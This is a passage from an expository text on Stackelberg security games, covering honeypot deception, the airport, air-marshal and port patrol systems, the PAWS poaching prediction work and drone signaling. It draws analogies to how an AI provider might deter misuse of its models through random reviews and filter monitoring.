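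Schlenker and colleagues proved that, under any arrangement, an aware attacker gains at least the average value of all the machines, which is about 5.3 here. A defender who can make every machine look the same, as with pooling in the honeypot games, can hold the attacker to that average.

The same trade-off appeared in randomly generated networks of 5 to 20 machines. Plans designed for naive attackers did much worse against aware ones, except in the smallest networks. Plans designed for aware attackers limited the damage but gave up a large advantage when the attacker was naive. Finding the best arrangement takes much longer as the number of possible appearances grows. A simple method disguised machines one at a time and repeated this in 1,000 random orders. It took under a second and came within 3.4% of the best result in networks of 15 machines.

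### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers usually know something about the defense and sometimes choose badly. Game theorists often model such mistakes with quantal response, in which a player picks better options more often than worse ones. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option with expected payoff U is proportional to exp(λU), where λ measures how reliably the player picks the best option. When λ is 0, all options are equally likely. If one of two options has an expected payoff 1 higher than the other, a player chooses it 73% of the time when λ is 1, 88% when λ is 2 and more than 99% when λ is 5.

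A policy that relies on ties can fail if the attacker makes small mistakes. In the warning example, attacking after a warning and leaving are both worth 0, so a quantal attacker attacks half the time, however high λ is. With 75 warnings in 100 days, total attacks rise from 25 to about 62. The defender can reduce these attacks by giving false warnings on only 50% of unguarded days. A warned attacker then expects to lose about 0.6 by attacking and, if λ is 5, attacks only 4% of the time. Total attacks fall to about 38, but a perfectly rational attacker would now attack on 35 days instead of 25.

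*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of this kind of precaution when placing honeypots. The study used four games, built from networks of 8 and 16 machines with real software vulnerabilities, each scored with two versions of a standard severity scale. The defender chooses how likely each machine is to have a decoy. The attacker sees these probabilities but not the actual placement, and picks one target. The study compared a standard Stackelberg plan, which assumes the attacker always picks the best target and breaks ties in the defender's favor, with a plan that assumes quantal response.

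The two plans mostly covered the same machines with slightly different probabilities, although the researchers had expected the quantal plan to spread decoys over more machines. The difference in payoffs came from ties between machines. In the 16-machine game with the newer severity scale, the Stackelberg plan left five machines equally attractive to the attacker. Its calculated payoff of −76.92 depended on the attacker choosing one that suited the defender. Simulated quantal attackers split their attacks evenly among the five, which lowered the payoff to about −77.4. A quantal plan based on an assumed λ of 2 had a payoff between −77.36 and −77.15.

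With the older scale, the defender's loss from an attack varied much more across the tied machines, and the Stackelberg plan yielded about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1.

The quantal plan also kept its advantage when the defender guessed λ wrong. Rahman and colleagues paired each of six assumed values with each of six true values in all four games, and the quantal plan scored higher in all 144 comparisons. In the 16-machine game with the newer scale, its advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points.

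They then tested a single quantal plan against 18 simulated attackers, some of whom followed entirely different decision rules. It won twelve times, roughly tied twice and lost four times. Its best result was a gain of 1.08 points against an attacker who resolved near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. The losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came against attackers who nearly always or often chose the single best target. Those losses are a good measure of how much the defender gives up by taking the precaution. Rahman and colleagues also report that the quantal plan's calculated payoff was 0.4 to 2.4 points lower than the Stackelberg plan's, but this overstates the loss, because the Stackelberg figure assumes that ties break in the defender's favor.

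The paper's main result, gains of 46% to 175% across 25 variations of the game, is hard to reconcile with the payoffs in the main 16-machine game. There, the average payoff improved from −77.44 to −77.25, or about 0.2%. Rahman and colleagues call the absolute margins modest and emphasize their consistency. The evidence supports planning for imperfect attackers mainly because doing so has little downside.

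More capable attackers weren't always more harmful. In the 8-machine game with the newer scale, the defender did worst against an attacker with a λ of about 0.5, who was confused enough to be hard to steer but could still do harm. Rahman and colleagues suggest assuming a λ of 5 when no better estimate is available. But they modeled a single encounter with no learning, and took typical values of λ from experiments on physical security. An attacker who automates thousands of attempts could become more accurate over time.

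A defender can also estimate the attacker's preferences from past attacks. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) models attackers who choose machines by their visible features, such as the operating system and open ports, with the same kind of randomness as in quantal response. It proves that a defender can learn how much weight attackers give to each of m features by showing them m suitably different arrangements of those features and recording a manageable number of attacks on each. Honeypots let the defender collect this data without risking real machines.

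An attacker who knows that the defender is learning from attacks can fake some of them to mislead the defender. Shi and colleagues proved that the defender's estimates stay reasonably accurate if the faked share is small enough. With ten features, well-chosen arrangements, at least a 5% chance of attack on every machine and a target error of 10%, the guarantee covers only one faked attack in 8,000, and even then the error can reach 30%. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the method may tolerate more in practice, but a misuser who sends thousands of requests could easily exceed that share.

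## Security games at airports, on flights and in ports

Three American security agencies have used Stackelberg security games to schedule real patrols. Police at Los Angeles International Airport adopted a system called ARMOR in August 2007, the Federal Air Marshal Service began a pilot of IRIS in October 2009, and the US Coast Guard started using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built all three. The systems produce random schedules whose probabilities an attacker may know, and none relies on the attacker believing anything false, so they are a useful test of what a defender can achieve without lying.

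### Checkpoints and dog patrols in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles airport police can't put a checkpoint on every road to the terminals or a bomb-sniffing dog in all eight of them, so ARMOR chooses where the checkpoints and dogs go. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that police experts supplied the payoffs, which depend on the damage an attacker could do by a given route, the attacker's abilities, and the traffic, since a checkpoint on a busy road is more likely to miss someone. The game isn't zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may value the publicity.

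The police don't know who might attack, so the model includes several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability. It might put a 20% chance on a well-funded terrorist and 80% on an amateur. Including several types makes the best patrol odds much harder to compute. Conitzer and Sandholm's method would have to examine every combination of targets the types could choose, and four types with eight terminals make 4,096 combinations. ARMOR's algorithm, DOBSS, keeps the types separate inside a single optimization problem. It searches for the patrol odds that give the police the highest average payoff, given that each type attacks the target that is best for it. For the dog patrols, DOBSS solved games with four types within 80 seconds, while the older method could not finish with three types in 20 minutes.

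ARMOR then uses those odds to draw a schedule at random. With two checkpoints and three roads, the best plan might be to cover roads A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15% of the time, and B and C 15% of the time. Roads A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and road C 30% of the time. Officers see only the result of the draw, in a spreadsheet with a row for each time slot and a column for each location.

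The earlier schedules were easy to predict. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police used to run one checkpoint a day, leave it in place all day and move it in a fixed sequence. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police had varied the sequence somewhat but never used the same road two days running, so an attacker could safely take the road that had been checked the day before. Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watched five roads for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns. Against this attacker, ARMOR's schedules gave the police a higher average payoff than either a fixed cycle or a random schedule that never used the same road two days running.

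They also compared ARMOR with a uniform schedule, which sends dogs to every terminal equally often. On the model's payoff scale, six dogs on a uniform schedule scored −1.47 on average, while ARMOR scored 1.11 with three dogs and 4.41 with six. Comparing the schedules with equal numbers of dogs is partly circular, because ARMOR picks the schedule that scores best in the model. The result for three dogs is more informative, and suggests that, if the experts' payoffs are about right, good placement helps more than doubling the number of dogs.

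The field data are harder to interpret. Police at checkpoints found 4 drug offenses in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. In January 2009, they found firearms in seven stops. But Taylor and colleagues note that a larger security budget had meanwhile allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once. The extra checkpoints could account for the whole increase. Jain and colleagues themselves warn against drawing many conclusions from these figures.

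### Air marshals

The Federal Air Marshal Service puts undercover officers on commercial flights. It has far fewer officers than flights, and each officer has to fly a tour that returns to their home city. In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues describe two problems of scale that ARMOR didn't have.

The air marshal model needs four payoffs for each flight, for the defender and the attacker with and without a marshal on board. A single week of flights between the United States and one foreign region included 2,571 flights, which would require 10,284 payoffs. With IRIS, officials instead score general attributes, which might include the countries involved and the number of passengers, and the system calculates each flight's payoffs from those scores using a confidential formula. In a test on real data, this took 114 entries, and that number doesn't grow with the number of flights.

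The other problem was computing the odds. Three guards can cover ten sites in 120 ways, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with thousands of flights. But the payoff from an attack depends only on whether the attacked target has a guard. IRIS's algorithm, ERASER-C, therefore works with the probability of covering each tour instead of listing every combination. It solved the week of 2,571 flights in under 15 minutes.

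The algorithm still has to treat flights as separate targets, because a marshal flies a whole tour but an attacker chooses a single flight. Suppose one marshal can fly either a tour with two flights worth 5 each to an attacker, or a tour with one flight worth 9 and another worth 1. Both tours total 10, but if the marshal splits time equally between them, an attacker can choose the flight worth 9 and gain 4.5 on average. The best plan puts the marshal on the second tour 9/14 of the time, or about 64%, which limits the attacker's average gain to 3.2.

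Tsai and colleagues compared IRIS with two simpler schedules, using real flights but invented payoffs and numbers of marshals. For the full region, the defender's payoff was 19% lower under a uniform schedule and 9% lower under one that covered flights in proportion to their value. The 9% figure better measures what the game theory adds, because a sensible planner without it would at least give valuable flights more protection.

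No comparable information about IRIS in the field is public. The Air Marshal Service evaluated the system itself, told the researchers that it met the service's requirements, and started the pilot, but disclosed no details.

### Boat patrols

PROTECT schedules Coast Guard boats that guard ferries, terminals and other infrastructure in a port. The Coast Guard tested it first in Boston. According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard chose Boston because the port has relatively simple geography and a mix of infrastructure. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes a model with nine patrol areas, each containing one or more targets. A patrol starts and ends at the base area and has a time limit, so a crew can visit many areas briefly or a few for longer. Longer visits are more likely to stop an attack. A contractor's risk analysts set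 the payoffs based on the likely deaths, injuries and economic damage.

The number of possible patrols grows quickly with the time limit. PROTECT reduces this number by merging patrols that visit the same areas in a different order and discarding any patrol that another one beats. For 90-minute patrols, this cut the memory needed from 540 to 20 megabytes. After finding the best probability for each patrol, PROTECT uses those probabilities to draw one, then randomly picks an order of visits and a start time.

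Unlike the two earlier systems, PROTECT uses the quantal response model, which assumes that attackers make mistakes. The model's parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best target. Coast Guard experts ruled out both an attacker who chooses at random and one who never errs. The researchers then tried values of λ between 0.5 and 4 and chose 1.5, which gave the best average result across that range.

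Shieh and colleagues tested this plan against one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, under three kinds of error:

- **Crews depart from the schedule.** When the actual chance of covering a target differed from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, PROTECT did better against every attacker tested. The rational plan leaves many targets tied as the attacker's best option, so a shortfall at any of them creates a weak spot. PROTECT usually has only one such target.
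- **Attackers misjudge the odds.** This tended to help PROTECT, because an attacker who overestimates the protection at the weakest target may attack a better-defended one.
- **The analysts misjudge the attacker's payoffs.** Both plans did better than expected, and PROTECT kept its lead.

The last result is less reassuring than it sounds because the game was zero-sum. The defender had already planned for the attacker who would hurt it most, so any change in the attacker's goals could only help the defender. The test did not vary the defender's payoffs. If the analysts had undervalued a ferry terminal, for example, both plans would have protected it too little, and the simulation would not have revealed the mistake.

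Boston also provided a rare record of actual patrols before and after the switch to PROTECT, which shows directly that they became less predictable and better matched to the targets' value. Under the old schedules, patrols peaked on one day of the week and fell sharply on another, and crews visited valuable targets more often on some days than others for no evident reason. Under PROTECT, the weekly low disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits all week. The Coast Guard blurred the patrol counts for security, so outsiders can see the pattern but can't measure it.

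A team of mock attackers, which assessed the port as al-Qaeda might, judged that deterrence had improved. Crews had no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT and made several afterward, without more boats or staff. Industry partners said the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere. But the mock attackers had also influenced PROTECT's design, so they were partly reviewing their own work. They had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, and nobody can separate the effect of that guidance from the effect of the schedule.

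### Counting attacks that don't happen

These systems were meant to prevent terrorist attacks, but no study could measure whether they did. Taylor and colleagues explain that measuring deterrence requires knowing how many attacks never started because of the security measures. Terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that its security works, whereas poaching is frequent enough to count. Nobody knows how many weapons passed through ARMOR's checkpoints undetected, either.

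A controlled trial would not easily solve this. Jain and colleagues considered alternating old and new schedules for six months to a year, but everything else that affects security would have had to stay constant. Attackers watching the airport would also have seen a mixture of the two schedules and might have reacted differently than to either one alone. Taylor and colleagues add that switching off a security system as a test may be unethical. Live mock attacks can endanger the people involved, and researchers can learn little from a few of them about the many ways a real attack might go.

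The researchers therefore relied on indirect evidence. Taylor and colleagues describe a laboratory game about pirates guarding treasure, in which paid volunteers chose where to attack after learning the payoffs and, in some versions, the guards' odds. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform ones in every version, whether the volunteers knew the odds perfectly or not at all. This is better evidence than the simulations because real people made the choices, though they weren't terrorists. In an outside review, Israeli transport security specialists called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defenses.

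Jain and colleagues suggest that the most conclusive evidence may be that the agencies adopted the systems and kept using them. By that measure, the systems did well for at least a decade. *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (The Maritime Executive, 2013) reports that PROTECT had reached Los Angeles and Long Beach by early 2013. *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), reports that air marshals had used IRIS since 2009 and that PROTECT was scheduling patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports, but it gives only an introduction date for ARMOR. The survey is now eight years old, so it doesn't establish that any of the three is still running, and some of its authors helped build the systems. Adoption also shows only that the agencies found the software useful, which it could be if it saved hours of planning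 but deterred nobody.

### Persuading people to follow a random schedule

The published lessons are mostly about the staff. People are bad at randomizing and tend to fall into patterns, which is why the police wanted software. But people are also bad at recognizing randomness. During a 60-day test of PROTECT, a Coast Guard user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the program was broken. The program was working, and such gaps are expected. If each of 60 patrols starts at a random hour, the chance of missing any particular hour is (23/24)^60, or about 8%, so on average about two of the 24 hours will go unused. Another user suspected a fault because one area kept coming up, but that area was worth about ten times as much as the areas that rarely did. Shieh and colleagues had to write a layman's briefing on probability. A user who doesn't trust the draw may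 "correct" it, which would bring the patterns back.

Overrides have the same effect. ARMOR lets officers require or forbid a checkpoint, since they may have intelligence that the model lacks. In the example with three roads, forbidding a checkpoint on road C means A and B always have one and C never does, a gap that randomizing should prevent. ARMOR displays a warning when an override conflicts sharply with the calculated odds. In practice, officers chose not to change its schedules.

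Both the airport police and the Coast Guard disliked schedules that were too detailed. Airport officers objected that the first dog patrol schedules dictated handlers' movements too closely, and they preferred a looser version that let them respond to events. In Boston, the researchers first routed boats from target to target, then grouped the targets into areas after crews complained of micromanagement. The air marshals' staff needed IRIS to read and produce files in their existing formats, and the researchers spent months adjusting its screens.

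The researchers also worried about uncertain payoffs. When they quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, ARMOR's plan stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. In another test, changing the mix of two attacker types from 10–90 to 90–10 made no difference. Taylor and colleagues caution that other errors in the payoffs could change the schedule a great deal.

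### What a provider could borrow

Skilled human reviewers' time is scarce for an AI provider, as patrol boats are in port security. The provider could review accounts at random, giving more attention to those that could do the most damage while leaving every account some chance of review. It could also announce the policy. Television stations and *Newsweek* covered ARMOR, and Taylor and colleagues regard this visibility as a benefit. Honest customers would lose some privacy and perhaps some time, as did the drivers of the 285,589 vehicles that ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected by January 2009, but they would not be given false answers.

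Random account reviews would work best against misusers who need to keep an account. Suppose a provider reviews a random 5% of accounts each week and a review exposes a misuser 80% of the time. The weekly risk of exposure is 4%, but someone who depends on one account for six months has about a 65% chance of being exposed. Someone who needs a single answer and then abandons the account faces a risk of at most 4%.

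The penalty matters even more. If an attacker gains G from an undetected attempt and loses L when caught, deterrence requires a chance of detection above G / (G + L). A terrorist at an airport risks prison or death. If that loss is ten times the possible gain, a detection rate of about 9% is enough. A misuser with a free account may lose only the few minutes it takes to open another. If that loss is a tenth of the gain, the provider has to catch about 91% of attempts, far more than any random patrol catches. Sinha and colleagues describe a related family of models, called audit games, in which the defender chooses the punishment as well as the inspections. Researchers have applied these to privacy rules in American hospitals, where the people under audit are identifiable employees who could lose their jobs. Business customers with a contract and a verified identity are in a similar position,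 unlike anonymous users.

The airport models also assume that the attacker picks a target before seeing where the guards are that day. Shieh and colleagues did not model attackers who watch patrols in real time or coordinate several attacks, leaving both for future work. People who misuse AI models normally do both, since they can see at once whether a request has gone through and can send thousands in parallel.

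A provider can measure much more than an airport can, which is a great advantage. Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with fraud detection, where attacks are common, investigators can often tell afterward which alarms were right, and a company can test several defenses at once on live data. Misuse of AI models is closer to fraud in all these respects. A provider that keeps records can have experts examine a random sample of the conversations its filter allowed to estimate how much misuse the filter misses.

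Deterrence remains hard to measure even then, because a misuser who disappears may have given up or switched to another company's model. Taylor and colleagues count an attack that moves elsewhere as a success for the airport, since the airport's job is to protect itself. A provider that wants to prevent the harm, and not just avoid being its source, can't count a misuser's switch to another model as a success.

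## Security games against poachers

Poaching resembles repeated misuse of an AI model more than airport terrorism does, because attacks are frequent and the defender can learn from them. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that rangers remove more than a thousand snares a year from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda. The park covers almost 4,000 square kilometers, and at one point only 60 rangers patrolled it. Milind Tambe's group, which built the airport, flight and port systems, designed the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) to help rangers decide where to look.

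### Learning from patrol records

PAWS starts with the records rangers keep in SMART, a program that more than 800 protected areas use to log patrols. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) divides each park into cells of one square kilometer and each year into three-month periods. For each cell, the model receives fixed features such as slope, animal density and distance to the nearest river, as well as the distance rangers patrolled there in the previous period, because earlier patrols may deter poachers. From these it learns to predict whether rangers will find snares, cartridges or other signs of poaching.

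The records show only the poaching that rangers found. If rangers log a snare, it was there, but an empty record may mean that they missed one. Suppose poachers set snares in each of two cells in half of all periods. Rangers search the first cell thoroughly and find 80% of the poaching there, but they rarely visit the second and find only 20%. The records will show poaching in 40% of periods in the first cell and 10% in the second. A model that treated these figures as the true poaching rates would send rangers back to the first cell, and the gap in the records would grow. *Spatio-temporal trends of illegal activities from ranger collected data*, which analyzes records from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth park for 1999 to 2012, warns that researchers need to model patrol effort to reduce this kind of bias.

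Xu and colleagues reduce it by relying more on empty records from cells that rangers searched hard. They train up to 20 versions of the model and combine their predictions. Every version keeps all the records of poaching but drops empty records from cells where patrol effort fell below a threshold, which rises from one version to the next. With this method, the chance that the model ranks a cell where rangers found poaching above one where they found none rose by ten percentage points on average. The best version did this about 70% of the time in Murchison Falls, 72% in Queen Elizabeth and 78% in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. These scores still measure how well the model predicts what rangers record, since nobody knows where all the snares were.

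### Planning the patrols

For each cell, the model estimates how the chance of finding poaching rises with the distance patrolled. A planning program then searches for the mix of routes expected to produce the most finds, with each patrol limited in length and starting and ending at a patrol post. Snow (2016), in *Rangers Use Artificial Intelligence to Fight Poachers*, reports that PAWS also randomizes routes so that poachers can't learn the pattern.

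Xu and colleagues added a penalty for uncertain predictions. At the full penalty, a cell with a 40% predicted chance of a find and an uncertainty score of 0.5 counts as 20%, while a cell with a 30% chance and a score of 0.1 counts as 27%, so the program ranks the second cell higher. They report that the penalty increases snare detection by 30% on average. But they scored the plans made with and without the penalty on the penalized predictions, which favors the plan built to maximize that score, and no patrol has tested the figure. The penalty also steers rangers away from the areas with the least data. Xu and colleagues note that planners could instead use the uncertainty scores to send patrols to those areas.

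### Field tests

The first field test sent rangers to two areas of Queen Elizabeth for a month, without a control group. Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Taking it for a Test Drive*, then ran a controlled test there with 27 areas of nine square kilometers each. Five were high-risk areas, where the model predicted poaching in at least five of the nine cells, and 22 were low-risk. Rangers didn't know which were which. Over five months, they walked 130 km in the high-risk areas and recorded snares 15 times. In the low-risk areas they walked 322 km and recorded snares four times. The rate per kilometer was therefore about nine times higher in the high-risk areas. (Gholami and colleagues give a figure of twelve, apparently from rounded rates.)

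This result depends heavily on one area. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any snare sightings, and the standard deviation that Gholami and colleagues report implies that 12 of the 15 sightings came from one of them.

Xu and colleagues ran larger tests in places that rangers had rarely patrolled, again without telling them the predictions. The table shows the number of cells where rangers found signs of poaching, out of the number they patrolled, and the distance they covered.

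| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (72 km) | 5 of 21 (32 km) | 2 of 10 (13 km) |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (197 km) | 7 of 34 (83 km) | 1 of 13 (45 km) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (104 km) | 5 of 40 (111 km) | 0 of 36 (84 km) |

In a second Srepok trial, in February and March 2019, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and none of the low-risk cells.

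The Murchison Falls results are hard to interpret because rangers searched high-risk cells more thoroughly. They covered about 5 km per high-risk cell, compared with 2.1 km per medium-risk cell and 2.5 km per low-risk cell, and rangers find more snares when they search longer. For every 100 km walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells. But this measure is biased against high-risk cells, because a cell counts only once however long rangers search it. Srepok provides better evidence because, in the first trial there, rangers put similar effort into all three groups and the differences were larger.

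Rangers in Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month of testing, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. These removals were not all due to the model. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but in only 19 cells in the test areas over the whole two-month trial, so at least 13 of the 32 must have been outside the test areas. The number of rangers had also more than doubled since 2016.

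All these tests evaluated PAWS's predictions, but none compared its routes with those rangers would have chosen themselves. Rangers may already have known much of what the model learned. In Murchison Falls, they spent more time in the high-risk areas without being told which areas those were.

In 2020, Perrault and colleagues reported that work was under way to build PAWS into SMART. The figure of 800 protected areas often cited for PAWS is the number that use SMART, not the number that plan patrols with PAWS. In an undated account, SMART describes the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize as a good site for a further field test because rangers there had logged years of patrols.

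### Attackers who learn from success and failure

Early versions of PAWS predicted poachers' choices with a simpler behavioral model. Kar, Fang and colleagues compared it with several other models in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), using people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Players acted as poachers in a park with 25 cells and nine rangers. They saw the possible reward and penalty in each cell and the chance that a ranger would be there, then chose one cell for a snare. The same people played five rounds over several weeks. Before each new round, the researchers updated their model of the players and changed the patrol odds to match. They tested each model on a separate group, and an average of 38 people per group completed all five rounds.

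On average, 75% of players who had succeeded in one round chose a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who had failed. Some of this gap may reflect fixed preferences, because a player who likes lightly guarded cells will succeed more often and keep choosing them whatever the outcome. But Kar and colleagues' results suggest that a defender does better by taking past success and failure into account.

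The older models build on quantal response, but they score each cell by a weighted sum of its reward, its penalty and the chance of meeting a ranger. When Kar and colleagues fitted the basic version to the first round, it implied that players were attracted to rangers. The best plan against such players would be to guard the same cells every day and leave the rest unguarded.

The error arose because the model used the actual probabilities, while players underestimated small and moderate risks and overestimated large ones. With one set of fitted values, players treated a 20% chance of meeting a ranger as about 12%, and an 80% chance as 92%. Kar and colleagues corrected all the models for this before comparing them.

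Their own model, SHARP, also accounts for whether past attacks succeeded. For each kind of cell, it subtracts failed attacks from successful ones and divides by the total, so eight successes and two failures give a score of 0.6. It averages these scores over the rounds so far and predicts more attacks on cells with high averages. For cells unlike any that players have seen, it uses the scores of the most similar ones. The adjustment is at a quarter strength after the first round and reaches full strength only after the fourth, because early rounds provide data on how players respond to only a few levels of protection.

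This caution helped. In the first round, when there was no data yet, every group faced a "maximin" plan, which gives the defender the best result it can guarantee whatever attackers do. In the second round, all the models except SHARP did significantly worse than the maximin plan. On one map, the defender scored −5.26 with the basic model, compared with −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. The model behind the original PAWS did worst overall on both maps where Kar and colleagues tested it. Only the basic model ever made up its early losses, and on one map that took all five rounds.

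More data of the same kind would not have prevented these losses, because the first round showed only how players responded to one set of patrol odds, and the models then had to predict responses to very different ones. SHARP's small lead over maximin in the second round suggests that much of its early advantage came from not overreacting. An AI provider that redesigns its safeguards around the latest wave of misuse could overreact in the same way.

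The players weren't poachers and risked only a small bonus. A longer version of the study, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), adds experiments with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, and SHARP again did best in them. But real poachers don't see exact patrol odds, and they can talk to one another.

### Drones that bluff

The patrols described so far are unpredictable but not deceptive. Drones let rangers deceive poachers. Conservation groups fly drones with thermal cameras over parks at night, and a drone that spots a poacher can turn on its lights to suggest that rangers are coming. *Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty* (2020) points out that this signal can be a bluff when rangers are too far away to respond.

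Perrault and colleagues describe an early plan for these signals, which applied the two-stage warning model to drones and mixed some false warnings with the true ones. The plan assumed that a drone always detects a poacher, but trees hide people, and people look much like other warm objects in thermal images.

*To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) shows how missed detections change the best plan. Suppose, for illustration, that a poacher gains 4 from a successful attack and loses 6 if caught. A ranger is close enough to respond half the time, the drone misses 30% of poachers, and rangers respond only when the drone detects someone.

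| Out of 100 visits by a poacher | Visits | If the poacher carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, ranger nearby | 35 | Caught |
| Detected, no ranger nearby | 35 | Succeeds |
| Not detected | 30 | Succeeds |

If the drone turns on its lights only when it detects someone, the poacher sees them on 70 of 100 visits. A ranger is coming on half of those 70, so the poacher leaves whenever the lights are on. On the other 30 visits the lights stay off, and the poacher can safely carry on.

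The drone can do better by sometimes turning on its lights when it has detected nobody. A poacher who sees the lights can't tell whether the drone has detected them or whether a ranger is near. A poacher with these payoffs is willing to leave as long as the lights mean at least a 40% chance of a ranger. The lights can therefore be on during 17.5 of the 30 visits when the drone misses the poacher, which brings the total to 87.5 visits with lights on, 35 of them (40%) with a ranger near. Successful attacks then fall from 30 to 12.5. Because a missed poacher and an empty area look the same on camera, the drone has to turn on its lights about 58% of the time when its camera shows nobody.

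The full plan by Bondi and colleagues also sends rangers to check some places where nobody has detected a poacher. It can account for poachers who don't see the lights, perhaps because of trees. Bondi and colleagues proved that ignoring these missed signals can make the defender's losses arbitrarily large, because poachers carry on when the defender expects them to leave.

The plan was tested in simulated parks with ten targets, three drones and one ranger. As the rate of missed detections rose from 0 to 90%, the defender's average payoff fell by 12% with the new plan and by 210% with a plan that ignored misses. The simulated attackers exploited the weaker plan by going where the drones were. Their preferred target had a drone 68% of the time under that plan and 19% of the time under the new one.

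Better signaling couldn't fully make up for a camera that often missed poachers. In larger simulated parks, adding drones helped more than adding a ranger when the drones missed 30% of poachers, but less when they missed 80%. In a simulation based on likely poaching sites in a real park, a plan that didn't account for missed poachers did worse than using no drones.

Bondi and colleagues had a drone flying in South Africa, but they tested the signaling plan only in simulation, to support a possible future deployment. Their results therefore don't show how real poachers would react to the lights. The simulated attacker knows exactly how often the drone bluffs, which real poachers would have to find out.

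Poachers risk capture when they test whether a drone's lights are a bluff, which helps the rangers. In the example, a poacher who ignores the lights three times has only about a 22% chance of avoiding capture (0.6 cubed). Someone who suspects that an AI model's answer is a decoy can often test it without such a risk. A provider's bluff will therefore probably stop working sooner than a drone's, unless the attacker loses something by testing it.

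### Fewer snares, or snares somewhere else

When recorded poaching falls after a change in patrols, poachers may have given up or moved. Suppose poachers set 50 snares in each of two areas, and rangers find 40% of the snares in the first and 10% in the second, for a total of 25. The poachers notice and move 30 snares from the first area to the second. Rangers now find 8 in each, for a total of 16. Recorded snares have fallen by 36%, although the park still has 100 snares.

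The PAWS planning model can't represent this kind of displacement because it places a separate poacher in each cell, who decides only whether to attack that cell. In Kar and colleagues' game, by contrast, every player has to choose a cell, so better protection in one can only push attacks into others. The field tests don't show which model is closer to the truth, since they measured where rangers found snares, not how poachers responded to the patrols.

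The planning program makes the problem worse because its goal counts the snares rangers find but not the ones they prevent. If patrols scared every poacher away from a cell, the program would value that cell at zero and send rangers elsewhere. To test whether patrols deter poachers or only displace them, rangers could reserve some patrols for randomly chosen cells and search each one equally hard. If poaching fell in the heavily patrolled cells but rose in the random sample, the poachers would probably have moved.

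An AI provider faces the same problem when its filter flags fewer requests, because attackers may have found wordings that the filter misses. Its records are also biased like the rangers', because it finds the most misuse where it looks hardest. A provider that trains its filter on those records will tend to keep looking in the same places, even if no attacker plants misleading data. Rangers revise their patrol plans about every three months, but someone misusing a model can change tactics within minutes, so a provider would have to sample requests continually to notice the shift.

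## Reputation and learning over repeated encounters

Most of the models so far assume that the attacker knows the defender's policy. Real attackers have to infer it from what has happened to them and to others. A defender who expects many attackers therefore has a reason to consider later attackers when responding to the current one. In economics, a player's reputation is what others believe about it because of its past conduct. Attackers leave a record too, and an attacker who knows that the defender studies this record can use it to mislead the defender.

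### Fighting at a loss

In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson published one classic model of reputation, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published the other. Both models concern a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival does, the chain decides whether to start a price war, which would hurt the rival but cost the chain more than sharing the market.

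The same structure fits a provider that can sue people who misuse its model. Suppose it faces 100 attackers, one at a time, and each has seen what happened to the earlier ones. An attacker gains 1 if the provider does not sue and loses 1 if it does. Suing always costs the provider more than the single case is worth. If everyone knows this, the provider never sues. It has no reason to sue the last attacker, because there is no later attacker to deter. The last attacker knows this and will attack whatever happened before, so suing the 99th would deter no one either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier attacker, back to the first.

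Now suppose attackers think there is a 1% chance that the provider sues on principle, whatever the cost. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, an attacker stays away if that probability is above (1/2)^n, where n is the number of attackers left, including the current one. With seven left the threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8%, so the first 94 attackers all stay away. Even a provider without this principle would sue any of the first 93 who attacked, and would probably sue the 94th, because letting one case pass would reveal that it lacks the principle and lead all the remaining attackers to attack. (This assumes that deterring an attacker is worth more to the provider than a lawsuit costs.) Deterrence breaks down only with the last six, as the provider starts to let some cases pass.

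Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, note that in both 1982 models the defender can stay tough in all but the last few rounds. Attackers may be wrong about the provider's motives, but its threat is true in the sense that any of the first 93 attackers to test it would end up in court.

### At most six doubts

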